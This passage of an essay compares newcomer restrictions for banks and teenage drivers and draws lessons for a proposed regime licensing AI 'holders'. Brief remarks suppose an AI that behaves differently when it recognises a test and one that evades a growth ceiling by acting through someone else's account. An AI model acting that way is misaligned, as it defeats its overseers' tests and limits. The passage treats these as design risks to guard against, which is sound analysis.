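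Some early figures can still help supervisors predict which new banks will fail. DeYoung tested which measures from each new bank's accounts at the end of its first year predicted failure over 14 years. Larger, better-capitalised and more profitable banks were more likely to survive, while banks that had put more of their money into loans, or already had some bad ones, were less likely to. Ten of his 17 measures predicted survival for new banks, compared with only 4 of 15 for established banks. Starting capital predicted survival only for the new banks. He took this as support for the higher capital requirement that regulators introduced in the 1990s, after most of his banks had already failed or become stable.

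He also found that new banks failed more often in states that barred other banks from buying them while they were young. Legislators meant to keep speculators from founding banks just to sell them, but a weak bank that cannot be sold has one less way to avoid failure. Designers of an AI regime might want to let a sound holder take over a struggling one's contracts, even during the early stages.

### Age or a recession

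Bank failures peaked in 1988 and 1989, so the banks in DeYoung's sample went through the same recession at different ages. Those that opened in 1980 or 1981 fared much like established banks, with a failure rate that peaked at about 5 percent on his scale. The peak was 10 percent for banks that opened in 1982–83 and 14 percent for those that opened in 1984–85. He concluded that the typical new bank is about as sturdy as a small established one by age seven.

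The FDIC's choice of seven years in 2009 fits that result, but the result depends on when the recession came. A bank founded at the start of a long boom could turn seven without going through a downturn, and regulators could learn little from its record about how it handles one. Having been through a downturn may be a better condition for release from the limits than age, although regulators could hardly make a bank wait indefinitely for a recession.

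The FDIC had known for years that three years was probably too short. Yom (2005), in *Recently Chartered Banks' Vulnerability to Real Estate Crisis*, reported that because of DeYoung's research, the agency's off-site monitoring treated banks as young until they were eight years old. The formal limits still lasted only three years until the failures came.

### The banks of 2000–2008

Lee and Yom (2016), in *The Entry, Performance, and Risk Profile of De Novo Banks*, examined 1,042 community banks that opened between 2000 and 2008. By September 2014, 133 of them (12.8 percent) had failed, compared with 4.9 percent of small established banks. New banks in the 1980s had failed at nearly three times the rate of established ones, and these later banks failed at about two and a half times the rate. The capital rules of the 1990s clearly did not close the gap, and the small improvement is weak evidence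 about whether they narrowed it, because the studies chose their comparison banks differently and covered different crises.

The banks that failed were about seven years old on average when they did, and their finances started to deteriorate roughly three years earlier. Five years before failing, when most were probably two or three years old, they had higher median earnings than either the banks that survived or those that merged. An examiner who ranked young banks by profit at that point would have put many of the future failures near the top.

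Lee and Yom compared banks' mix of loans and found that only construction and land development lending was associated with a higher chance of failure. Lenders often set aside part of such a loan to pay its interest until the building is finished, so a failing project can look up to date on its payments for years. More than half of the failures were in the South Atlantic states, including 42 in Georgia.

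The failures were cheap by the standards of the crisis. The failed banks averaged $216 million in assets and cost the insurance fund about $8.9 billion in total. They made up 27 percent of all bank failures between 2008 and 2015 but only 14.3 percent of the cost. One large lender, IndyMac, cost more than all of them together. In September 2015, 634 of the new banks were still open, with $214 billion of loans on their books.

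DeYoung had argued earlier that regulators should not try to make new banks failure-proof, because a small bank's failure does society little harm and every extra capital requirement discourages someone from starting one. His argument also depends on the limits on size. Regulators can reasonably release newcomers after three years, knowing that many will fail later, only if most of them are still small when they do. An AI holder could grow far faster after release than a community bank, which would make releasing it after three years much riskier.

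### Is three years long enough?

Jones, Myers and Wilkinson defend the shorter period in a more recent paper, *Considering Bank Age and Performance for De Novo Status*. Using the accounts of American banks from 1995 to 2018, they trained a statistical model to tell banks up to three years old from banks at least 14 years old by their capital, loans, earnings and funding, and then applied it to banks of every age. The model classed almost all one- and two-year-old banks as new, gave mixed results for banks between two and three, and classed most banks older than three as established. They concluded that three years is a reasonable cutoff, but noted that some banks mature sooner and others much later, so supervisors might do well to consider performance as well as age. In 2020 the Federal Reserve shortened its period of extra supervision for the new banks it oversees from five years to three.

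But their test measures resemblance, and on DeYoung's account a new bank comes to resemble an established one partly because it has used up its capital cushion and its loans have started to go bad. We would therefore expect a bank to look ordinary at three years old, just before its most dangerous years. A test based on failures points to a limit of seven years or more.

No single length suits every bank, and a regulator can lift restrictions at different times. It could lift the cap on growth after three years but keep yearly examinations until year seven, since examinations cost a healthy bank less than a ceiling on its size. The FDIC's 2009 policy extended nearly all the restrictions at once.

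### Changing supervisors under a limit

A longer period also gives an entrant more time to look for an easier supervisor. American banks can choose between the OCC, which supervises national banks, and a state authority paired with either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, and they can switch later. Whalen (2012), in *Recent De Novo Bank Failures*, followed 1,015 banks that opened between 1996 and early 2003 until mid-2010. He found no evidence that banks that started with a national charter and kept it failed more often than state banks.

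About 75 of the banks, just over 7 percent, changed their main federal supervisor. Those that gave up a national charter for a state one were significantly more likely to fail, and so were state banks that moved between the FDIC and the Federal Reserve. None of the seven state banks that moved to the OCC failed, but that is too small a group to draw firm conclusions from.

Weak banks may have sought gentler examiners, or gentler examiners may have let banks take more risk. Whalen worked for the OCC and his results favour it, so independent confirmation would help. Congress evidently saw a problem, because the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 lets a weak bank's current supervisor block it from changing its charter. An AI holder could move between countries more easily than a bank can change its charter, and a similar rule for AIs would need governments to honour one another's refusals.

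### Whether longer limits kept new banks away

New charters almost stopped around the time the FDIC lengthened the period. Adams and Gramlich (2014), in *Where Are All the New Banks?*, count an average of more than 130 new banks a year between 1976 and 2009 and only four in total from 2010 to 2015, excluding subsidiaries of existing banks. McCord, Prescott and Sablik (2015), using a different count, put the rate since 2010 at about three a year.

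Bankers and their lawyers partly blamed the seven-year period. *De Novo Bank Formation*, by Arciniegas, Kane and colleagues, lists it alongside a weak economy, low interest rates and an FDIC that had become hesitant after public criticism for approving so many banks that failed.

Adams and Gramlich, two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, tried to separate the effect of regulation on bank openings from other causes. Using data from 1976 to 2013, they modelled whether a new bank would open in a given county in a given year based on local income, population and credit quality, the Federal Reserve's interest rate, and the regulations in force. They then predicted how many banks would have opened after the crisis if regulation had not changed, and estimated that at least 75 percent of the decline in new banks would have happened anyway.

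Low interest rates hurt new banks more than old ones. A new bank has no older loans made at higher rates, and it keeps more than a fifth of its assets, on average, in very short-term loans to other banks. Its margin between interest earned and interest paid therefore closely follows the Federal Reserve's rate. The correlation was 0.92 for new banks and 0.27 for the largest existing ones.

Existing banks also opened far fewer branches in new markets over the same years, although the seven-year period did not apply to them. The OCC was also receiving hardly any applications for new national banks, which were not subject to the period either. This second comparison is weaker because a national bank also needs deposit insurance and would have faced the same hesitant FDIC.

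Subtracting the 75 percent from 100 does not give the effect of regulation. If low interest rates alone would have deterred most founders, stricter rules alone might have deterred many of the same people, and the two effects cannot be separated in the data because both changes came at the same time. Adams and Gramlich acknowledge that they cannot measure the separate effect of regulation.

Later events cast doubt on both explanations. The FDIC restored the three-year period in 2016. Interest rates rose to 2.5 percent in 2018 and above 5 percent in 2023, and community banks' income rose with them. Still, few new banks opened. In *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation*, Jones, Myers and Wilkinson (2026) count an average of 185 new banks a year from 1960 to 2006 and fewer than seven a year from 2010 to 2024. They think technology is the main cause, because online banking lets a large bank serve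 a town where it has no branch, and a new bank cannot spread the cost of software over as many customers. In their model, regulation and higher opening capital also reduced the number of new banks.

Their explanation is plausible but hard to confirm. They have one observation for each year from 1960 to 2023, and they measure technology by national spending on computers and software, which has grown almost continuously. Anything else that changed steadily over those decades could produce a similar result. Still, the length of the supervision period seems unlikely to have been what kept most founders away.

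The shortage of new banks also makes the 2016 decision hard to evaluate. About a hundred banks opened between 2010 and 2024. If their failure rate matched that of banks that opened in 2000–2008, about 13 would eventually fail. Those failures would be spread over many years and different local economies, so regulators would learn little from them about whether three years had been enough.

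## Setting a fixed ceiling: caps on deposits, customers and assets

Under a capital ratio, a new bank can grow as fast as investors will fund it. Some supervisors set a fixed limit instead. Britain and Australia have let new banks open with a small limit on their deposits, and Singapore starts its digital banks under a larger limit that rises in steps. German, British and American supervisors have also imposed fixed limits on banks whose controls did not keep up with their growth.

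### Opening for business with £50,000

A new British bank can choose to start in a stage called mobilisation. It has a licence and appears on the public register, but it may hold no more than £50,000 of deposits in total, enough for fifty customers with £1,000 each. The stage should last no longer than 12 months.

The Bank of England says a licence makes it easier for a firm to raise money, hire staff and sign contracts with suppliers. Before it is licensed, the firm needs a finished business plan, a chair, a chief executive, usually a finance chief, and enough capital for this stage. Its computer systems may exist only in outline. The authorisation letter lists the remaining work, and the new bank reports its progress and submits its board papers every month.

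Supervisors lift the cap when the bank has completed everything on the list and corrected any problems they found, such as poor governance. The bank doesn't need a minimum number of customers or a period of good results. It must apply at least three months before its 12 months end, which leaves about nine months for the work. The regulator has six months by law to decide on a complete application, so a bank that applies at the deadline could still be waiting when the 12 months end. Banks often underestimate how long the work takes, especially building and testing their systems, and one that doesn't finish may lose its licence.

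The cap limits deposits but not loans, which a bank can fund with its owners' money. Recognise Bank received its restricted licence in November 2020, and FF News quotes the bank as saying it was already lending to small businesses when the regulator lifted its deposit limit. The Bank of England (2025) counts a bank as new for 12 months after its restrictions end.

### Australia's two million dollars

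The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which licenses the country's banks, created a restricted licence in 2018 for small firms that could not yet meet its full standards. A holder had two years to meet those standards or, as APRA put it at the launch, leave the industry.

APRA's *ADIs* (2021), an information paper for new entrants, gives the later version of the limits. A restricted bank could hold at most A$2 million in government-protected accounts and A$250,000 for any one customer, which is also the most the government guarantees. APRA expected the bank's balance sheet to stay near or below A$100 million. Depositors had to have a personal connection to the bank, so most were staff, their families and their friends.

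The bank also had to hold capital of at least A$3 million plus a reserve, normally A$1 million, to pay for closing down, or 20 percent of its assets if that was more. It also had to keep enough cash and similar assets to cover all its protected deposits plus the reserve. With the full A$2 million of deposits and the normal reserve, a bank therefore had at least A$4 million of capital and A$3 million it could pay out quickly. Before taking any deposits, it needed a plan for repaying all its depositors from its own resources, without the government guarantee.

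APRA kept the ceiling at A$2 million, although one respondent to its consultation asked for A$5 million and another complained that a bank could not test its market with A$2 million from friends and relatives. APRA (2021) replied that the bank did not need to test its market, only to show that its systems were ready for the public, and that a small sum was enough for that. APRA could relax its other standards during the restricted stage because it was confident that a failed entrant could repay its depositors. It added that a higher limit would require a matching increase in capital, so the bank would still have to raise money.

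An AI holder could meet a similar condition before signing its first contract by filing a plan for ending its commitments and posting a bond larger than the most its customers could lose. This is easy if the AI sells small jobs for prepaid fees, but much harder if a customer could lose more than the price of the job, as with the hospital software mentioned earlier.

### The jump from A$2 million to no ceiling

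Dodd, Lauer and Wong reported in *New banks, new rules* that Volt was the first firm to get a restricted licence. Xinja, another online bank, followed. Both later got full licences, which removed the A$2 million limit.

Xinja then attracted several hundred million dollars of savings by paying high interest before it had a lending business to cover the cost. In December 2020 it announced that it would return the money. FX News Group's *APRA extends IN1Bank's licence as restricted ADI* reports that Xinja finished doing so the next month and that APRA revoked its licence in February 2021. The restricted stage could not have revealed this weakness, because paying too much interest on A$2 million costs very little.

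APRA was already reviewing its approach by then, and in March 2021 it said the regime needed to focus more on whether a business would last and less on winning the licence. The revised rules of August 2021 required a restricted bank to launch at least one product that earned income, and one deposit account, before it could apply for a full licence. They also allowed APRA to keep a limit on deposits after the full licence and to remove it once the bank had shown controlled growth. APRA described controlled growth as assets and liabilities rising at similar rates while the bank can still close down in an orderly way. Xinja would not have met this standard, because its deposits had grown far ahead of its loans.

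Under the 2021 rules, APRA also would not let a firm keep an unused "shell licence". It generally expected a newly licensed bank to open to the public within six months, and a bank that had not launched after 12 months could lose its licence. The American three-year period has no such activity test. An AI regime would need one, because a dormant AI holder could otherwise earn a clean record by doing nothing.

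Volt closed in 2022, after the changes, when it could not raise enough money to continue. It had held a full licence since 2019, so it never faced the stricter entry test.

### Why Australia gave up its restricted licence

APRA's July 2025 discussion paper, *Improving the licensing framework for authorised deposit-taking institutions*, reports that APRA had granted seven restricted licences since 2018 and that five of those firms had moved to full licences. APRA had granted 17 full licences altogether, and six of those 17 banks had since left voluntarily, including two of the five that had started with restricted licences. Nobody had applied for a restricted licence in more than four years.

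Two of the five banks that started with a restricted licence exited (40 percent), as did four of the other twelve (33 percent). With so few banks, that difference doesn't show that a restricted start was worse. The two groups also weren't alike, since APRA expected subsidiaries of large companies and foreign banks to apply for a full licence directly. *Revolut launches local bank after securing ADI licence* (Squires, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Revolut, a large international payments company, had obtained an unrestricted licence.

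Kane (2026), in *RADI program to be scrapped*, names Alex Bank and Avenue Bank as the most recent firms to reach full licences, in 2022 and 2024. A third, in1bank, returned its licence in May 2026. At least three of the five have therefore gone. The owners lost their money, but depositors did not, because voluntary exits of this kind return deposits.

Capital was the main difficulty. A bank that lends out A$2 million of deposits at three percentage points more than it pays on them earns A$60,000 a year, which would not cover one executive's salary. It must still employ managers, build its systems and keep its capital above the minimum. APRA's *A more efficient and transparent bank licensing framework* (2026) reports that entrants said they struggled to do this for two years. APRA had hoped that the restricted licence would reassure investors, but firms still found it hard to raise money after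 getting one.

Former entrants suggested a shorter process, but the Australian Finance Industry Association (AFIA), a trade group, wanted a longer one. In its submission, AFIA (2025) asked APRA to keep the restricted licence, extend it beyond two years, let firms add products in phases and raise their capital requirements in stages. More time under the same A$2 million ceiling would only have increased losses, so the extension makes sense only with the other changes, which would have let a bank earn more over time.

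APRA agreed with the former entrants and said in May 2026 that it would discontinue the restricted licence. All applicants now have 12 months to show that they meet a single set of criteria, and APRA aims to decide within about three months after that. APRA's *Licensing for authorised deposit-taking institutions* (2026) records the release of the final framework on 10 November. A start-up has to be ready before it opens, though it will still face less detailed scrutiny than a large lender.

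One fault may have been APRA's own slowness. Its assessments had taken 20 months on average, and some more than three years. In1bank needed an extension to its restricted licence partly because APRA was rewriting the rules while the firm waited. APRA said that the delay was beyond the firm's control and that the extension set no precedent. A better rule would pause the deadline automatically whenever the regulator causes a delay. AI holders would need that protection too, particularly if missing a deadline meant losing the right to trade.

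### Singapore's rising ceiling

Singapore relaxes its limits on new digital banks in steps before lifting them. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank and financial regulator, invited applications for digital full banks in 2019. These have no branches but can eventually offer everything an ordinary bank does. A new one needs at least S$15 million of capital and may take up to S$50 million in deposits, with no more than S$75,000 from any one person. At first it can serve only a limited group of customers and offer only simple products.

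The authority then raises the deposit limit and the capital requirement together, as the bank meets its targets and satisfies supervisors that it manages risk well. All the deposit caps end when the bank has both S$1.5 billion of capital and a satisfactory record, which the authority expected to take roughly three to five years.

In December 2020 the authority picked a venture of the ride-hailing company Grab and the telephone company Singtel, which opened GXS Bank, and the internet company Sea, which opened MariBank. GXS started serving the public in 2022 and MariBank, at first by invitation, in 2023. Both lost money in their early years. GXS at first let each customer deposit only S$5,000. If every customer deposited the maximum, it could take 10,000 customers within its S$50 million allowance, compared with 667 at S$75,000 each. The lower limit gave it far more experience of opening accounts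 and handling payments with the same amount of money at risk.

A designer of an AI regime could do the same. A cap of $100,000 on an AI's total contracts would allow two deals of $50,000 or a thousand of $100. Adding a low limit on each deal would steer the AI towards many small deals, which would give much better evidence of whether it keeps its promises. They would be weaker evidence of how it would handle large deals, where it has more to gain by cheating, so the limit on each deal would have to rise as well.

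The British and Australian ceilings permit very little exposure. Suppose a bank makes ten loans of £5,000, and that 4 percent of a good lender's loans go bad compared with 12 percent of a bad lender's. The chance that all ten are repaid is 0.96 to the tenth power, or 66 percent, for the good lender and 0.88 to the tenth power, or 28 percent, for the bad one. A perfect record is therefore only 2.4 times as likely to come from the good lender. With 400 loans, the good lender would expect 16 failures and the bad one 48, and supervisors would rarely confuse them. Even with 400 loans, this assumes supervisors can wait for the loans to mature, which takes longer than 12 months.

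A bank with fifty customers can show that its payments arrive, its statements are right and it can return a deposit on request. APRA claimed only this for its limited launch. It would be a mistake to treat passing this stage as evidence about honesty, judgement or the ability to run something a thousand times larger.

### Ceilings on banks that grew too fast

Monzo, an online British bank, started in mobilisation in 2016 and grew quickly after regulators lifted its £50,000 deposit limit in April 2017. It had about 600,000 customers in 2018 and more than 5.8 million in 2022. By 2020 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices how British financial firms behave, was worried that Monzo's checks for financial crime had not kept up with its growth. The FCA barred the bank from opening accounts for high-risk customers until the checks improved.

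Other supervisors have imposed limits of this kind after finding problems:

| Bank | Limit | Start and end | What had to improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo (United States) | Total assets no higher than at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion | February 2018 to June 2025 | The board's oversight and the management of risk |
| Monzo (Britain) | No accounts for new high-risk customers | From August 2020 | Checks on customers and other controls on financial crime |
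| Starling (Britain) | No accounts for new high-risk customers | From September 2021 | Controls on financial crime |
| N26 (Germany) | 50,000 new customers a month, later 60,000 | Late 2021 to June 2024 | Controls on money laundering |

In 2021 BaFin, the German financial supervisor, fined N26, an online bank based in Berlin, €4.25 million for reporting suspicious transactions late. It also appointed an outside monitor to report on the bank's progress and limited how many customers the bank could add. The cap applied to the rate of growth, not to size, so N26 could still gain 600,000 customers a year. BaFin raised the limit to 60,000 a month in December 2023 and removed it in June 2024, when it judged that the controls had improved enough. Slower growth gave N26 time to repair its controls, but some of its reports in 2022, after the cap began, were still late. BaFin fined the bank another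 €9.2 million for them in May 2024.

The Wells Fargo cap was much blunter. After staff under pressure to meet sales targets opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for, the Federal Reserve froze the size of the whole bank. To end the freeze, Wells Fargo had to write plans for better board oversight and risk management, get the Federal Reserve to accept them, carry them out, and have an independent reviewer check the work. This took more than seven years. Supervisors eased the cap once, in April 2020, by excluding the bank's pandemic emergency loans to small businesses.

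An open-ended cap gives a bank a strong reason to fix the problem, since its rivals keep growing. But it sets no deadline for supervisors, and the bank suffers if they are wrong or slow. If the cap applies to an AI, the lack of a deadline could undermine the promise of future rights that gives the AI a reason to keep the peace. The authority could reduce this danger by publishing a list of what has to improve, as British regulators do for a bank in mobilisation, and by letting an independent reviewer certify each item.

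### Breaking the limit

Monzo and Starling each agreed to a restriction on opening accounts for high-risk customers, then breached it for about two years. Monzo opened accounts for more than 34,000 such customers between August 2020 and June 2022, and the FCA fined it £21.1 million in July 2025. Starling opened more than 54,000 accounts for 49,000 high-risk customers between September 2021 and November 2023, and the FCA fined it just under £29 million in autumn 2024.

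The wording of the limits helps explain the delay. A ban on high-risk customers depended on the bank's own judgment of who was high-risk, which it made using the same weak systems that had led to the restriction. Monzo had accepted customers who registered implausible addresses, including Buckingham Palace and 10 Downing Street, so it could not reliably identify the customers it had promised to refuse. Starling presumably believed its automatic sanctions screening was working until January 2023, when it discovered that the system had been comparing customers with only part of the official list since 2017.

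The fines come to about £620 for each customer Monzo took on in breach of its limit, and £590 for each at Starling. They were also for weak controls, so the penalty for breaking the growth limit alone was lower. Whether that is enough to deter a young bank depends on how much an extra customer is worth to it and how likely it thinks it is to be caught. If it expects the FCA to catch only one breach in four, a £600 fine deters it about as much as a certain fine of £150.

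These breaches look more like incompetence than calculation, and a larger fine does little to correct incompetence, whereas testing would do more. Before Monzo resumed ordinary growth, the FCA could have submitted a few hundred fake applications, some of them high-risk, and counted how many the bank accepted. Examiners could test an AI holder this way far more cheaply than a bank, but they would have to disguise the tests well, because an AI that recognised them could behave differently.

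### A number or a ratio

Supervisors usually find a fixed ceiling easier to check than a capital ratio, but only when the thing they count needs no judgement. Deposits suit a ceiling best because the bank owes each customer an exact sum, which the customer also knows, and these sums only need adding up. Counting new customers is almost as simple, but the British limits failed at the harder task of deciding which of them were high-risk.

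Total assets are partly an estimate, because a bank has to judge what its loans are worth. Under a capital ratio, a bank can grow larger than it should by hiding bad loans, but under a fixed asset ceiling those loans take up room that it could use for better ones if it admitted the loss. The Federal Reserve's cap on Wells Fargo's total assets therefore gave the bank no reason to overstate its size. The Federal Reserve also compared the bank's average assets over two quarters with the limit, so Wells Fargo could not comply just by shrinking for a day.

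A fixed ceiling also stops a fast grower sooner. Suppose a bank has assets *A*, grows at a rate *g* a year, and may not exceed *C*. It reaches the ceiling after

ln(*C* ÷ *A*) ÷ ln(1 + *g*)

years. Under a capital ratio the ceiling starts at *C* but rises with the bank's capital. If capital grows at a rate *k*, the bank reaches its limit after

ln(*C* ÷ *A*) ÷ ln((1 + *g*) ÷ (1 + *k*))

years, and never reaches it if *k* is as large as *g*. Take a bank with $50 million of assets and $8 million of capital. The 8 percent ratio allows it $100 million, so compare that with a fixed limit of $100 million. If the bank doubles every year, it hits the fixed limit after one year. If its investors add enough money to increase its capital by half each year, it takes 2.4 years to reach the ratio's limit. If they double its capital each year, the ratio never stops it. A bank that grows by 10 percent a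 year would take more than seven years to reach the fixed limit, and most regimes would have released it by then.

A fixed ceiling is also better than a ratio for limiting an AI that grows rich without borrowing, because a ratio would never stop it. Some regulators have similarly limited the number of driverless cars a company may run.

A fixed ceiling is arbitrary. A limit of $1 million means something different for an AI that writes greeting cards and one that runs warehouses, and inflation lowers its real value every year. Supervisors who set the limit too low learn nothing and exhaust the entrant, as in Australia. If the next stage has no ceiling, they also discover large-scale problems only once the entrant is already large. Singapore reduces these problems by requiring more capital for each higher ceiling, which combines fixed ceilings with capital requirements.

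A ceiling also limits only what the authority counts. Recognise could lend its owners' money while its deposits stayed the same. Wells Fargo could earn more from fees, which add little to a bank's assets. APRA noticed the problem with prepaid cards. Money held on a restricted bank's own cards counted towards the A$100 million limit, and APRA told firms not to build up new balances there. But if the bank put its name on a card that another company issued, APRA set no size limit, because the other company owed customers the money. That is reasonable if the other company is also supervised. An AI holder that reached its ceiling could act through somebody else's account in the same way, so the authority would need to know whose money it was as well as how much there was.

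## Restricting risky situations: graduated driver licensing

Graduated driver licensing (GDL) bars new drivers from the most dangerous trips, mainly those late at night or with a car full of friends, and lifts these restrictions in stages. Unlike caps on new banks, which limit how much business they do, GDL doesn't limit how many miles a new driver covers. New Zealand introduced the first full scheme in 1987, according to *Pathways linking car transport for young adults and the public health*. Florida introduced the first American scheme in 1996, and Dee, Grabowski and Morrisey (2005), in *Graduated driver licensing and teen traffic fatalities*, report that most states had one within about eight years.

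### Three stages

A learner may drive only with a fully licensed adult in the car. She usually has to hold her permit for some months, and in most American states a parent must certify that she has practised for a set number of hours. After passing a road test, she gets an intermediate licence, which lets her drive alone by day but not late at night and often limits her to one young passenger or none. The last restrictions end after a set period or at a set age.

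American states set their own graduated licensing rules. Williams (2007) surveyed these rules across the fifty states and the District of Columbia in *Contribution of the components of graduated licensing to crash reductions*, and most of the table comes from his review.

| Component | Common American setting |
|---|---|
| Minimum age for a learner's permit | 14 to 16 |
| Time a learner must hold the permit | Six months (38 of the 51 jurisdictions) |
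| Supervised practice | 40 or 50 hours, often including 10 at night |
| Minimum age for driving alone | About 16 |
| Night restriction | From 11 p.m. or midnight until early morning |
| Passenger restriction | One teenage passenger, or none, for at least six months |
| Minimum age for a full licence | 17 or 18 |

New drivers are most dangerous at the start. *Shaping the Habits of Teen Drivers* (Moore and Morris, 2021) found from licence and police records in New South Wales, Australia, that drivers crashed half as often in the last three months of their first year of driving unsupervised as in the first three. A limit of a year or two therefore covers the most dangerous period, whereas new banks mostly fail after their limits end.

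Some trips are also far more dangerous than others. Williams cites a study in which 16- and 17-year-old drivers had 1.99 deaths per million trips when driving alone, 2.76 with one passenger and 5.61 with three or more. Moore and Morris cite an estimate that, per mile, American teenagers driving late at night with several friends die at more than 50 times the rate of those driving alone by day.

A little arithmetic shows why this matters for the design of a limit. If a share *s* of an activity is *r* times as risky as the rest, it accounts for

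*rs* ÷ (*rs* + 1 − *s*)

of the total harm. If 1 percent of a teenager's miles are 50 times as risky as the others, they cause about 34 percent of the deaths. A ban on those miles would remove a third of the danger and leave her 99 percent of her driving. The real figures in New South Wales were less extreme but similar in kind. Late-night trips with two or more passengers produced 2.8 percent of first-year drivers' reported crashes and 18.3 percent of the deaths.

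### What the laws did to crash rates

Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling (2011) reviewed the research on graduated driver licensing (GDL) in *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers*, written for Cochrane, a network that publishes systematic reviews of health evidence. The review covered 34 studies, with a median fall of 15.5 percent in 16-year-olds' crash rates, according to Temple University's *Graduated Driver Licensing Laws* (2019). The reviewers concluded that GDL works, that the size of the benefit varies, and that stricter programmes appear to save more lives.

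Many evaluations compare one state's crashes before and after its law, so anything else that changed at the time can distort the result. In *Graduated Driver Licensing Programs and Fatal Crashes of 16-Year-Old Drivers*, Chen, Baker and Li (2006) compared 43 states with one another as well as over time. For each quarter from 1994 to 2004, they recorded which of seven graduated licensing components each state had. They then calculated the number of 16-year-old drivers in fatal crashes per 16-year-old resident, adjusting for season, the general trend and lasting differences between states. They left out the year before each law, when teenagers might rush to get a licence, and the year after, when many drivers still held licences under the old rules.

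Three-stage programmes were associated with an 11 percent lower rate of fatal crashes among 16-year-olds, with a plausible range of 1 to 20 percent. States with at least five of the seven components had rates 18 to 21 percent lower than states with none, while states with fewer than five showed no reliable improvement. Chen and colleagues ran the same analysis on drivers in their twenties, whom the laws did not cover, and found no significant change, so safer cars or better roads are unlikely to explain the result. Campaigns aimed only at teenagers could still have contributed if states tended to run them alongside new laws.

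Chen and colleagues divided crashes by all 16-year-olds, licensed or not, because they wanted to measure the benefit to the whole population. This method counts a teenager who never gets a licence as a success for the law, so a 20 percent fall in crashes could come from better driving, fewer dangerous trips, or fewer teenagers driving at all.

### Which restrictions matter

The same study provides little evidence about the effects of individual components, because states usually adopt several at once. Programmes with a waiting period of at least three months and a night restriction cut fatal crashes by 21 percent if they also limited passengers, by 18 percent if they also required 30 hours of practice, and by 16 percent if they did both. These differences could easily be due to chance.

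NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, tried to separate the effects of the components by combining 14 studies in its *Meta-Analysis of Graduated Driver Licensing Laws* (2015). Crash rates among 16-year-olds were 40 percent lower under programmes that included a 12-month learner period and 12 percent lower under those that included a six-month period. But these figures also include the effects of everything else the state introduced alongside the learner period.

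Studies that isolated a single component found fewer effects. Limiting a novice to one teenage passenger for at least six months cut 16-year-olds' fatal crashes with a passenger in the car by 20 percent. Neither learner periods of up to six months nor night restrictions starting at midnight had a reliable effect on crashes. NHTSA warns that the samples were small, so the studies may have missed an effect of the midnight rule.

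There are good reasons to expect night driving restrictions to have a small effect. Williams found that in 1995, before most states had a night rule, 14 percent of 16- and 17-year-olds' fatal crashes happened between midnight and 6 a.m., and 32 percent happened after 9 p.m. A restriction that halved fatal crashes during its hours would therefore prevent 7 percent of them if it started at midnight and 16 percent if it started at 9 p.m. Many parents also restricted night driving before the law required it. In California, 79 percent of parents said before the law that they never let their child drive after midnight in the first six months, and 89 percent said so afterwards.

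Required practice hours have a surprisingly poor record. *National Study of Teen Driver Licensing Systems* (Masten 2011), a dissertation covering fatal crashes in every US state from 1986 to 2007, found that every licensing component except supervised hours had at least one setting that reduced teenagers' fatal crashes overall. New South Wales began requiring 50 hours in 2000, and Moore and Morris cite research finding that this reduced crashes. They also cite two studies of the later increase to 120 hours, neither of which found any further gain. American states mostly take parents' word for the hours, while Australian states make learners keep logbooks and fine people for false entries.

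An authority setting limits for an AI holder would face the same problem if it relied on the developer to certify supervised hours. If it required access to transaction records, it could check them much more easily than a state can check a family's practice driving.

### Two verdicts on California

California's law of July 1998 required learners to hold a permit for six months and practise for 50 hours, 10 of them at night. Once licensed, new drivers under 18 could not drive unsupervised between midnight and 5 a.m. for a year, or carry passengers under 20 for six months. A parent, principal or other suitable adult could sign a note allowing exceptions for work, school or family needs.

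In *Evaluation of California's Graduated Driver Licensing Program* (2003), Masten and Hagge of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles tracked monthly crash rates from 1994 to 2001 and found no overall reduction among drivers aged 15 to 17. They did find small reductions in the situations the restrictions covered, with about 153 fewer night crashes and 878 fewer crashes with teenage passengers a year. These estimates are rough. The department estimated that the passenger rule prevented 975 injury and fatal crashes, which is more than its estimate for all crashes the rule prevented, so the two figures cannot both be right.

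The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers, then studied the same law and found that 16-year-olds' crash rate per head fell by 23 percent. According to Newswise, which distributes research announcements, night crashes fell by 27 percent and crashes with teenage passengers by 38 percent.

Susan Ferguson, the Institute's head of research, said that both teams had used time-series analysis, which fits a pattern to past data and then looks for a break when the law starts. She thought the department had not accounted for all the trends in 16-year-olds' crashes before the law, including some of the seasonal variation. Missing a trend can change the result. If crashes had been rising by 5 percent a year, for example, a flat rate after the law would be a success, but a model that missed the rise would show no effect.

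Masten and Hagge had other explanations for the small effect. Many families already followed the rules before the law, and others ignored them afterwards. About half of new drivers obeyed the passenger rule for the full six months, and 60 percent stayed off the road after midnight for the full year. Many teenagers applied for permits earlier, so the longer holding period did not delay their licences. California had also run a milder scheme since 1983, which had probably already prevented some crashes. These reasons are sensible, but they don't explain why another team found a large effect in the same state.

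The choice of age group doesn't explain the difference either, because the department repeated its analysis for 16-year-olds alone and still found no fall. Two other studies published in 2004 reported falls of 28 and 17 percent. Three of the four teams found a substantial fall, so the department's result is probably mistaken. But estimates for this one law range from zero to 28 percent, so the precise size of the benefit is uncertain.

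Like the Californian evaluators, an AI regulator would probably have only one regime and no states without the limits to compare it with. It could avoid some of the trouble they had by introducing a limit at different times for randomly chosen groups of AI holders.

### Whether the limits teach

The California department also found that total crashes among 18- and 19-year-olds rose by about 19 percent after the law, or roughly 9,500 a year, though their injury and fatal crashes did not change significantly. If the department's model handled trends badly, the estimated increase is suspect too.

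Masten returned to the question in a 2011 study with Robert Foss and Stephen Marshall, which covered every state from 1986 to 2007. They compared programmes that restricted both night driving and passengers with programmes that restricted neither. The study's abstract appears in the State of Connecticut's *Journal of the American Medical Association Issues Report on 16-to-19-Year-Old Drivers* (2011). The figures in the last column are their estimates multiplied by the average rates, so they are only approximate.

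| Age | Drivers in fatal crashes per 100,000 people a year | Difference under a strong programme | Implied change per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28.2 | 26% lower | −7.3 |
| 17 | 36.9 | 9% lower (uncertain) | −3.3 |
| 18 | 46.2 | 12% higher | +5.5 |
| 19 | 44.0 | 5% higher (uncertain) | +2.2 |

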